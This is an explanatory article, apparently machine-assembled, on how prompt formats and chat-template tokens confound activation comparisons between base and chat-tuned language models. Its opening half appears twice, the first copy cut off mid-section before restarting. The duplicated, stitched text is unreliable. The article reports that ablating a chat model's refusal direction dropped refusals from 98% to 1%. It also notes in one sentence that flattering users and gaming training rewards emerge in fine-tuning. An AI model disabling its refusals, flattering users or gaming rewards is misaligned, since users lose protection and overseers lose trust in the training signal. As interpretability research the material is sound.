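# Confounds in comparing the activations of base and chat-tuned language models

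## What is being compared, and what can distort the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Developers build chat assistants from such networks in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the network to a very large body of text, which yields a base model that continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they turn the base model into a chat model, which answers users in dialogue. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the network learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or other models prefer. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as giving the correct result of a calculation.

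A chat model has the same architecture as its base model, and its post-training starts from the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers can therefore run both models and look for what post-training changed inside. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, call this model diffing. They argue that fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. They add that several behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as flattering the user or gaming the training reward, emerge during fine-tuning.

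Comparing the activations of a base model and its chat-tuned version isolates the effect of the tuning only if nothing else differs between the two runs, but the input usually differs too. The base model gets plain text, often with worked examples, because without them it may not attempt the task. The chat model gets a conversation in its chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking. A difference in activations can then come from the tuning, the input, or both.

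### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is the value of the vector at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that several of these studies use, has 32 layers, and its vector has 4,096 numbers.

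A position can draw on earlier positions through attention, but not on later ones, and the model produces its answer from the last position. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains, this means that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. The activations on a statement and the activations where the answer forms are therefore separate things to measure, and post-training could change one without changing the other. The activations on a statement also depend on everything before it, so adding four examples or a template header before a sentence can change its activations even if the sentence itself stays the same.

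### How researchers compare activations

The simplest method is to subtract one vector from the other and take the length of the result, which is the distance between them. Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Neither number shows which property of the text the difference relates to.

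A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a known label from activations. If it succeeds on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the label in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show that the model uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

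A difference-in-means direction needs no fitting. For truth, it is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones:

t = mean of h(s) over true s − mean of h(s) over false s

Researchers can use the vector t as the weights of a probe. They can also add it to a model's activations to see whether the answer flips.

Patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, run a model on "The city of Paris is in France", store its activations, and insert them one at a time into a run on "The city of Seattle is in France". If inserting an activation moves the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carried something the answer depends on. The stored activation can also come from a different model.

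Sparse dictionaries break an activation into a sum of a few learned directions, each meant to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder does this for one model. A crosscoder does it for two models at once. This should reveal concepts that only the chat model has, but with some versions of the method, many concepts that both models share are wrongly identified as exclusive to the chat model.

### A truth probe and a false statement about Seattle

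Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published 1,496 statements about cities for studying truth in language models. "The city of Seattle is in France" follows the same pattern. To build a truth probe, a researcher feeds many such statements to a model, takes the activation at the last token in a middle layer (the 12th, in Du and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B), and computes the direction from the activations of false statements to those of true ones. The activation for the Seattle sentence should land on the false side.

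Suppose a chat model answers that the Seattle sentence is true. This answer has two possible explanations, which a probe can help distinguish. If the probe still puts the activation on the false side, the model represents the statement as false but answers that it is true. If the activation has crossed to the true side, the representation has changed. A comparison with the base model can then show whether post-training changed what the model represents or only how it responds.

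The probe may pick up wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier that uses only the words, and the classifier's accuracy is close to chance on most of the truth datasets. In one transfer test, with training on city statements and their negations and testing on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the classifier scored 0.50, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

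In practice, a model's answers do not always match its internal representations. Laubrock tested six base models, and the chat models made from them, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and measured sensitivity. This score is 0 at chance, negative when true and false are in the wrong order, and at most 4.54 for this set. In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, the probe scored 4.54 and the model's own answers scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, both scored 4.54. At first glance, the training changed only the answers.

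The same study found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The probe was perfect both before and after supervised fine-tuning, while the model's answers improved from 0.80 to 3.36. Laubrock then patched the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, but only at the tokens of the statement. At layer 12, this transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes the statement. The probe did not detect this change because it read the last position instead, and because its score was already at the maximum and could not rise.

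### The thin-wrapper claim and the deep-reshaping claim

There are two broad views of how much post-training changes a model internally. The thin-wrapper claim is that it leaves internal representations nearly intact and mainly changes how the model responds. The deep-reshaping claim is that it substantially changes what the model represents or how it computes.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) introduced the word "wrapper" for the minimal transformation that fine-tuning typically added on top of a model's underlying capabilities. In its small synthetic settings, fine-tuning rarely altered those capabilities, and a few steps of further training restored one that had seemingly been lost. The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023) is closely related. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via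 Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) quote its claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They group the support for the hypothesis by whether adaptation needs few training examples (about 1,000 in one well-known case), few changed parameters, or only a good prompt. They also complain that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", which let critics refute a version that its supporters may not hold.

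One measure of adaptation counts the information needed to adapt a base model to a task, and by that measure 151 kilobytes is enough for strong performance on some tasks. This result does not show that activations change little, because a small amount of information can produce a large internal difference. For example, one vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and adding it at every position would change every activation in a layer.

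The claims need separate predictions for activations, with both models reading the same Seattle sentence in the same surrounding text. If the thin-wrapper claim is right about truth, a probe trained on the base model should work on the chat model almost as well as the chat model's own probe, and the two probes' truth directions should have high cosine similarity. Patching the base model's activations into the chat model at the statement should not change its answer, and any differences between the models' activations should be mostly at positions after the statement. The deep-reshaping claim predicts that swapping the statement's activations between the models changes their answers. It also predicts that either the base probe loses accuracy on the chat model or truth becomes clearly easier or harder to read from the chat model's activations.

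Published results are mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a safety probe from each of four base models, unchanged, to that model's instruction-tuned version. The probes' AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) started around 0.9 and changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. However, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning shifted and compressed several directions for alignment-related concepts, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards largely preserved them.

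Du and colleagues found that, within one model family, a truth probe transferred from the base model to the chat model but a refusal direction largely did not. The base model's probe classified city statements in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with 95.9% accuracy, against 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations lowered this to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction lowered it only to 95%. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a given property transfers than whether a model's properties transfer in general.

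### Splitting the measured difference

The predictions above assume that both models read the same text, but studies often give them different text. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper on confident errors, prints its prompts in full.

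## What is being compared, and what can distort the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Developers build chat assistants in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the network to a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they turn the base model into a chat model, which answers users in dialogue. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the network learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or other models rate higher. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as giving the correct result of a calculation.

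The chat model has the same architecture as its base model and starts out with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers can therefore run both models and look for what fine-tuning changed inside. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) call this model diffing in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They argue that fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. They add that several behaviours that worry safety researchers emerge during fine-tuning, such as flattering the user or gaming the training reward.

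Comparing the activations of a base model and a chat-tuned model isolates the effect of chat tuning only if nothing else differs between the two runs, but the input usually differs too. The base model gets plain text, often with worked examples, because it may not attempt the task without them. The chat model gets a conversation formatted with its chat template, which adds fixed text and special tokens to mark who is speaking. A difference in activations can then come from the tuning, the input, or both.

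### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in several of these studies, has 32 layers, and its residual stream vector has 4,096 numbers.

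Through attention, a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The model produces its answer from the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. The activations on a statement and the activations where the answer forms are therefore separate measurements, and post-training could change one without changing the other. Because of attention, the activations on a statement also depend on everything before it, so adding four examples or a template header before a sentence can change its activations even if the sentence is unchanged.

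### How researchers compare activations

The simplest method measures the distance between the two vectors by subtracting one from the other and taking the length of the result. Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. You can't tell from either number which property of the text the difference concerns.

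A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known label from activations. If it succeeds on texts outside its training set, the activations carry that information in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show that the model uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the information's presence alone.

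A difference-in-means direction needs no fitting. For truth, it is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones:

t = mean of h(s) over true s − mean of h(s) over false s

The vector t can serve as the weights of a probe. Researchers can also add it to a model's activations and check whether the answer flips.

Patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) run a model on a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", store its activations, and insert them one at a time into a run on "The city of Seattle is in France". If inserting an activation moves the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carried something the answer depends on. The stored activation can also come from a different model.

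Sparse dictionaries break an activation into a sum of a few learned directions, each meant to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder does this for one model, and a crosscoder does it for two at once. A crosscoder should reveal concepts that only the chat model represents, but some versions wrongly flag many shared concepts as chat-only.

### A truth probe and a false statement about Seattle

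Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published a set of 1,496 statements about cities for studying truth in language models. "The city of Seattle is in France" follows the same pattern. To build a truth probe, a researcher feeds a model many such statements, takes the activation at the last token in a middle layer (the 12th, in Du and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B), and computes the direction from the activations of false statements to those of true ones. The activation for the Seattle sentence should then fall on the false side.

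Suppose a chat model answers that the Seattle sentence is true. A probe can help show whether tuning changed what the model represents or only how it responds. If the probe still puts the activation on the false side, the model represents the statement as false but answers otherwise. If the probe puts it on the true side, the representation itself is different, and a comparison with the base model can show whether post-training is responsible.

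The probe may be picking up wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier that uses only the words, and its accuracy is close to chance on most of the truth datasets. In one transfer test, from city statements and their negations to negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, this classifier scored 0.50, while the published probes reached 0.96 and 0.99.

A model's answers can differ from what its activations represent. Laubrock tested six base models and their chat versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and measured sensitivity. This score is 0 at chance, negative when true and false come out in the wrong order, and at most 4.54 for this set. In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe of the model's activations scored 4.54 and the model's own answers scored −0.88. After post-training, the answers also scored 4.54 and the probe's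 score was unchanged. On a quick reading, post-training seems to have changed only the answers.

In the same study, OLMo 2 7B, another open model, showed a similar pattern. The probe was perfect both before and after supervised fine-tuning, while the model's answers improved from 0.80 to 3.36. Laubrock then patched the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, only at the tokens of the statement. At layer 12, on a subset of 100 statement pairs, this transferred 82% of the improvement. So fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes the statement. The probe did not detect the change because it was fitted to the last position instead, and its score was already at the maximum.

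### The thin-wrapper claim and the deep-reshaping claim

Claims about how post-training affects a model fall into two broad groups. The thin-wrapper claim is that it mainly changes how the model responds and leaves internal representations nearly intact. The deep-reshaping claim is that it substantially changes what the model represents or how it computes.

An early use of the word "wrapper" is in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). In small synthetic settings, fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, the wrapper, and a few steps of further training restored a capability that seemed lost. The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023) is similar. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and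 that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) sort the support for this hypothesis by what adaptation needs: few training examples (1,000 in Zhou and colleagues' own case), few changed parameters, or only a good prompt. They also complain that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, so critics could choose a reading and attack it.

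Their definition counts the information needed to adapt a base model to a task, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes is enough for strong performance. But an adaptation that takes little information can still change the model's activations a lot. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and adding it at every position would shift every activation in a layer.

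The two claims predict different things about the activations when both models read the same Seattle sentence in the same surrounding text. If the thin-wrapper claim is right about truth, a probe trained on the base model should work on the chat model almost as well as the chat model's own probe, and the two models' truth directions should have a high cosine similarity. Patching base activations into the chat model at the statement should not change its answer, and any differences in activations should be mostly at the positions after the statement. The deep-reshaping claim predicts that the base probe loses accuracy on the chat model, or that truth becomes clearly easier or harder to read from the chat model's activations, and that swapping the statement's activations between the models changes their answers.

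Published results are mixed on whether tuning preserves a model's internal representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a safety probe from each of four base models, unchanged, to that model's instruction-tuned version. The probe's AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, started around 0.9 and changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning shifted and compressed several directions for alignment-related concepts, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards largely preserved them.

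Du and colleagues found both outcomes in one model family. A truth probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy when applied to the activations of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. The base model's refusal direction, however, had little effect in the chat model. The chat model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. It refused 1% when they removed its own refusal direction from the activations, but 95% when they removed the base model's. It therefore makes more sense to ask which claim holds for each property than to ask about the model as a whole.

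### Splitting the measured difference

These predictions assume that both models read the same text. The prompts in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, show how much the texts can differ. The base model gets an instruction, two solved questions, and then the real question, followed by "A:" for the model to complete. The chat model gets the instruction and the question inside template markers, but no solved questions.

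Call the base model's prompt p_b and the chat model's prompt p_c. For the Seattle sentence, p_b might be four labelled statements followed by "The city of Seattle is in France. This statement is:", and p_c a user's turn that asks whether the statement is true, followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Write h_base(p) and h_chat(p) for the activations of the two models on prompt p, at a fixed layer and at the last position. The usual measurement is

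h_chat(p_c) − h_base(p_b)

Both the weights and the prompt change between these two terms. To separate them, one has to pass through an intermediate case, and there are two to choose from. Changing the weights first and the prompt afterwards gives

h_chat(p_c) − h_base(p_b) = [h_chat(p_b) − h_base(p_b)] + [h_chat(p_c) − h_chat(p_b)]

where the first bracket is the weight effect on the base prompt and the second is the input effect in the chat model. Changing the prompt first gives

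h_chat(p_c) − h_base(p_b) = [h_base(p_c) − h_base(p_b)] + [h_chat(p_c) − h_base(p_c)]

which is the input effect in the base model plus the weight effect on the chat prompt. Both lines are exact, and they need not agree on the size of the weight effect. They differ by the interaction:

interaction = h_chat(p_c) − h_base(p_c) − h_chat(p_b) + h_base(p_b)

The interaction is the weight effect on the chat prompt minus the weight effect on the base prompt. If it is zero, post-training shifts the activation by the same amount on both prompts, and there is a single weight effect to report. Otherwise, the weight effect depends on the prompt and can only be stated for a particular one.

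A confound is anything other than the weight effect on the property under study that changes the measured difference. The input effect is the obvious example, and it can be large. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains truth probes on the same factual tasks with and without an instruction in the prompt. In early and middle layers, the two probe directions were nearly perpendicular, even though the weights were the same. If one prompt had gone to a base model and the other to its chat model, chat tuning would have appeared to greatly change the truth direction.

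### Four invented scores

The algebra works for any quantity with one value per combination of model and prompt, including probe scores. The scores below are invented. Each is the gap between a fixed truth probe's average output on true statements and its average output on false ones, so a larger score means a clearer truth signal.

| Invented probe scores | Plain prompt (p_b) | Chat template (p_c) |
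|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Chat model | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The usual measurement compares the chat model on its template with the base model on plain text, which gives a difference of 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1. The weight effect, from switching base to chat weights on the same input, is 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 on plain text and 2.1 − 0.5 = +1.6 under the template. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 1.6 − (−0.2) = 1.8. The input effect, from adding the template to the same model, is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 in the base model and 2.1 − 1.8 = +0.3 in the chat model. The total is 0.1 whether the weights change first (−0.2 + 0.3) or the input changes first (−1.5 + 1.6).

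The 0.1 difference is poor evidence that chat tuning is a thin wrapper, since it is small only because a gain of 1.6 and a loss of 1.5 nearly cancel. A researcher who has only that number will miss this and report a thin wrapper. The −0.2 difference is better evidence for a thin wrapper because both models get the same prompt, but it covers only plain text, which is not how people normally use a chat model. The +1.6 difference, which also holds the prompt fixed, supports the opposite conclusion, since the truth signal under the template is about four times as strong after tuning as before. The weakness of that comparison is the base model's score of 0.5. The base model may have seldom or never seen the template's markers in pretraining, and a score that drops on unfamiliar input is little evidence of what the model represents on familiar input.

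Averaging the two weight effects gives 0.7, which doesn't match the effect under either prompt. Reporting the effect separately for each prompt is safest: tuning hardly changed the truth signal on plain text but raised it a lot under the template. The four numbers aren't enough to tell whether the rise reflects a new way of representing truth or only familiarity with one template.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose tuning had changed nothing, so that the chat model also scored 2.0 on plain text and 0.5 under the template. The usual measurement would be 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, so the unchanged model would appear to have lost most of its truth signal.

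### The same split in real comparisons

Laubrock's data contain a real case similar to the invented one, though it concerns the models' answers rather than probes. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German textbook summary. The OLMo 2 base model had a sensitivity of −0.12 on the plain prompt, and the chat model had −0.16 on its template, a difference of only −0.04. But the chat model scored −0.44 on the plain prompt, so the weight effect there was −0.32, and the template offset most of it by adding 0.28. Laubrock calls the same-prompt contrasts clean and marks the cross-format ones as confounded. Laubrock did not run the base models under the template, so the interaction between weights and template can't be computed from these data.

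Du and colleagues' truth result also belongs in the plain column. The main text describes prompts with four examples, but the appendix specifies that Du and colleagues learned the truth directions from the bare statements. Their finding is therefore a weight effect on plain text. It is good evidence that tuning preserved the direction on plain text, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for text in the chat template.

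*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports measurements for all four cells for three pairs of models. Nakamura subtracted base activations from chat activations on 200 harmful requests and counted how many directions account for 95% of the squared size of the differences. For Llama-3.1-8B, the usual measurement gave about 46 directions out of 4,096, but using the template on both models reduced the count to 12. The count fell by a factor of 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

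A large part of what looked like a many-sided change was thus formatting. The count measures how spread out a difference is, though, and not how big it is, so the 12 is weak support for a thin wrapper. Much of it also rests on one shift that all the requests share: once Nakamura subtracted that shift, the Llama count rose to about 78. (The "difference-in-differences" in that paper subtracts the shift on harmless requests. It is a different quantity from the interaction defined above.)

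Other studies test each model with each prompt format to explain behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) runs base and chat models with and without the template as a control on its main comparison. *As a Language Model* (2026) calls switching the template on and off "a legitimate way to separate weights from deployment format". This works for measuring the effect of the input, but when weights and format interact strongly, as in the invented scores, a single number can't describe the effect of either.

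Even with matched prompts, the comparison can mislead, because the weight effect is a difference between activation vectors, while the claim is about how the model represents truth. If tuning made every activation 20% longer, the gaps between a fixed linear probe's scores would grow by 20%, but true and false statements would be exactly as easy to tell apart as before. If tuning moved the truth signal to a new direction, the old probe would fail even though the model still separates the Seattle sentence from a true one. Both are real effects of the changed weights, but either can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the chat model represents.

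## Chat templates and special tokens

Giving both models the same prompt prevents differences in input from causing differences in their activations. Using the chat model's template for that prompt matches how people use the chat model, but the base model may not have learned the template's special tokens during pretraining. The template also adds positions that have no counterpart in plain text. Omitting it can distort the comparison too, because the chat model has learned to gather information at those positions.

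### One template, token by token

Google's Gemma 2 models use a fairly simple template. With the Seattle sentence as the user's message, the chat model reads these tokens and then starts its answer:

| Place | Token | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | marker for the start of the text | special |
| | marker that opens a turn | special |
| | the word "user" | ordinary |
| | line break | ordinary |
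| Message | "The city of Seattle is in France." | ordinary |
| After the message | marker that closes a turn | special |
| | line break | ordinary |
| | marker that opens a turn | special |
| | the word "model" | ordinary |
| | line break | ordinary |

The template adds nine tokens, four before the message and five after it. Four of the nine are special tokens. The other five are ordinary words and line breaks, which are common in web pages but rarely appear in this arrangement. Llama 3's template has more markers. One opens a header that names the speaker, another closes the header, and a third ends the turn.

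The position of the last token depends on the prompt's format. In plain text it is the full stop after "France", and in the chat template it is a line break five tokens later, where the chat model produces the first word of its answer. A researcher who compares the two models' activations at the last token may therefore be comparing the end of a sentence with the start of an answer.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the template's four opening tokens can change the activations on the Seattle sentence, but its five closing tokens cannot. Only the opening tokens can therefore confound a comparison of how models encode the sentence. The closing tokens affect what a model does with the sentence afterwards.

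### Tokens the base model may not have learned

At each position, the residual stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model stores for that token. Embeddings start out random, and a model can learn how to use a token only from text that contains it. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before pretraining and reserve some entries for markers they will need later. If the pretraining text contains no conversations in the template, the base model's embeddings for those markers carry no information about their role.

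An arbitrary embedding also affects what information the marker's position receives from earlier text. In each layer, attention computes a query from the vector at a position, and the query determines which earlier positions it draws on. A marker with an arbitrary embedding produces arbitrary queries, at least in the early layers, so its vector may end up containing little information about the Seattle sentence. Later positions can then attend to the marker and receive whatever information its vector contains.

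A truth probe at the closing marker could then score near zero in the base model even if that model clearly represents the sentence as false at the full stop. The same probe might work well in the chat model, which has trained on many conversations. Post-training would then appear to have created a representation of truth, when it had only taught the model to carry an existing one a few tokens further.

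Under-trained tokens are a problem in language models beyond chat markers, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) addresses how to detect them automatically. In an appendix to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, unlike the Gemma models, have "a very different embedding" for some template tokens. They therefore replaced those tokens with ordinary ones before comparing the base and chat models. They used two line breaks for the marker that opens a header, and four hash signs for both the marker that closes a header and the marker that ends a turn.

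This is good evidence that Llama's markers are unusual, but weaker evidence that the base models never trained on them. An embedding can also stand out because the token had an unusual role in training, or because post-training changed the embedding a lot.

Unfamiliar markers may also have affected Nakamura's count of directions. With the template on both models, the low count for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on one shift common to all requests. If the base model processes Llama's markers incorrectly, it probably does so in a similar way every time, because the template doesn't vary, and this would produce a common shift. Matching the prompts also reduced the count more for Llama than for Gemma, whose markers Minder and colleagues left in place. But post-training could equally have added a common shift, and three pairs of models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

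Researchers can easily check whether a particular base model has learned a chat template. They can compare the embedding of a template marker with those of reserved vocabulary entries that no text uses. If the embeddings are similar, the marker is probably untrained. They can also give the model the first part of a template and measure how much probability it assigns to the fixed tokens that follow. Some base models pass because their pretraining data already contained conversations in a template.

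### Chat-only latents at template positions

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using activations from layer 13 of 26 on a mixture of web text and conversations. Both models read the same text, so differences between their activations come from their weights. In the more reliable crosscoder, 134 of 73,728 latents were chat-only, meaning that the latent's vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its vector for the chat model.

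Of these latents, 40% (about 54) activated mainly on template tokens. For 67%, at least a third of all activations were on template tokens. That is a lot for a handful of tokens per turn. The share varies widely between latents, as in these examples from the same crosscoder:

| What the latent responds to | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has just refused a request | 96.6% |
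| A request for detailed information | 93.3% |
| A joke | 68.3% |
| A request to rewrite something | 58.7% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| A false statement by the user (latent 14350) | 16.0% |
| A false statement by the user (latent 62019) | 47.5% |

The closing tokens are a sensible place for such information because they can attend to the whole message and come before the answer. Often, only the end of a message makes it clear that the message is a joke or a request to rewrite something.

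The two latents for false statements are relevant to the Seattle example. Dumas and colleagues show that latent 14350 has an activation of about 48 on a sentence that puts the Eiffel Tower in Texas and 0 on one that puts it in Paris. It activates mostly outside the template. Latent 62019 responds to similar errors, but almost half of its activations are on template tokens. A chat model may therefore represent the error in the Seattle sentence both within the message and just before it answers.

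The base model may still represent the sentence as false. Du and colleagues tested their truth probe on bare statements, and it worked on both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A base model could encode the error in the statement's tokens without carrying it to the template tokens. Minder and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that now activates in different places. The second possibility is hard to rule out for latents that activate mainly on template tokens, since little in the base model's training would have led it to represent anything at those tokens.

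A chat-only latent at the template is evidence of changed weights, but it can support either claim about post-training. It fits the thin-wrapper claim fairly well if the base model already represents the concept at other positions, and the deep-reshaping claim if the base model doesn't represent it anywhere. To tell which is true, a researcher has to look for the concept at other positions in the base model, for example by training a probe to detect false statements from the activations at the end of the message.

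### Replacing activations only at the template

The latents show where the two models differ, but not whether the difference affects the answer. Minder and colleagues tested this with a form of patching that treats template positions differently from the rest. The data were 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and responses that the chat model had written. The procedure has four steps:

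1. Run the base model and the chat model on the same conversation, and store both sets of layer-13 activations.
2. Build a mixed set, with the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else.
3. Put the mixed set into the chat model at layer 13 and let its remaining layers predict each next token.
4. Measure the KL divergence between these predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. It is 0 if the two are identical.

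Written out, with x for the text up to and including the current token, the mixed activation is

h_mixed(x) = h_chat(x) if the last token of x belongs to the template, and h_base(x) otherwise

The baseline replaces nothing at the template, so the chat model's later layers receive base activations at every position. If post-training had changed nothing of importance before layer 13, the baseline divergence would already be close to 0. The results are averages over the full response and over its second to tenth tokens:

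| Activations given to the later layers | KL, full response | KL, tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations everywhere | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Chat activations at the template, base elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |

Restoring the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone removes 50% of the divergence over the full response and 70% over the early tokens. These figures exclude the first response token because the chat model predicts it at the template's final line break, where the mixed set already contains the chat model's own activation. Including it would have overstated the reduction.

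The early tokens matter because they often determine what kind of answer follows, such as a refusal or a list of instructions. They come right after the template, so there is little earlier response text to influence them. Later tokens depend more on the response so far, where the mixed set contains base activations, which may be why the improvement is smaller when measured across the full response.

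Minder and colleagues repeated their replacement experiments on 700,000 tokens from real conversations with other chat models and got qualitatively similar results. Because other models wrote the responses, the text was unusual for Gemma, so this helps test whether the pattern depends on Gemma's own writing.

Dumas and colleagues found that adding the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the difference between the models at every position closed about 60% of the gap. Closing half the gap from the template alone seems like a lot next to that, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages may not come from the same set of tokens.

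Part of this effect may arise because the base model processes the template badly. Its activations there would then be poor input for the chat model's later layers, and replacing them with almost anything more suitable would help. The 50% would partly measure how badly the base model processes the template. Gemma's template embeddings don't seem to have the problem that Llama's have, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model can still process trained tokens badly when they appear in an unfamiliar arrangement.

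Two further runs would help. One would restore chat activations at the same number of positions inside the message, to show whether the effect is specific to the template or would occur with any few positions near the answer. The other would restore them everywhere except at the template. The shares for the template and for the other positions need not add up to 100%, because the same information can be available in both places.

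### Safety information in the template region

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied the same positions. They use "template region" for the fixed text between the user's instruction and the start of the model's output. In Gemma, this is the five closing tokens. They hypothesized that chat models base safety-related decisions too heavily on information gathered there, and they found in their experiments that this pattern was widespread across several chat models.

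This supports the idea that chat models gather information at the template, which the Gemma experiment alone does not fully establish. But the finding is about post-trained models, so it locates the information without showing how much of it the base models already contained, perhaps at other positions.

The token position at which activations are read also matters when comparing refusal in base and chat models. The chat model may gather the relevant information five tokens after the last word of a harmful request. If so, finding nearly the same activations in both models at that last word doesn't show that post-training changed only the model's answers and left its representation of harmful requests alone.

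### How the template can exaggerate or hide a change

Averages over all positions are the easiest way to exaggerate. The average distance between two models on a conversation is

average = (n_m × d_m + n_t × d_t) / (n_m + n_t)

where n_m and n_t are the numbers of message and template tokens, and d_m and d_t are the average distances at each. Take invented distances of 1 at the message and 10 at the template. With the eight tokens of a short sentence and Gemma's nine template tokens, the average is 98/17, or about 5.8. With a message of 200 tokens, it is 290/209, or about 1.4. The models are exactly as different in both cases, yet the short message makes post-training look four times as powerful. Special tokens such as the start-of-text marker can also have very large activations, which makes an average of raw distances even less reliable.

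Reading only the last position avoids the averaging but can also exaggerate the difference between the models. At the final line break, the chat model is about to answer a user, while the base model may be continuing a document containing unfamiliar symbols. A large distance between their activations there combines the effect of post-training on the representation of the Seattle sentence with the base model's failure to process the text as a chat.

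Treating the template as noise leads to the opposite error. Masking the template keeps it in the input but ignores the activations at its positions, so the chat model still behaves normally and the activations on its response tokens can still depend on the template. Removing the template changes the input, so the chat model may behave differently at every later position. Either method would almost eliminate the refusal latent from the data, because 96.6% of its activations are on template tokens.

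A crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained without the chat template, on the same layer of the same Gemma models, may show this loss. Minder and colleagues analysed it and found 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384 (1.6%). Their own crosscoder of the same type, trained with the template, had 3,176 out of 73,728 (4.3%).

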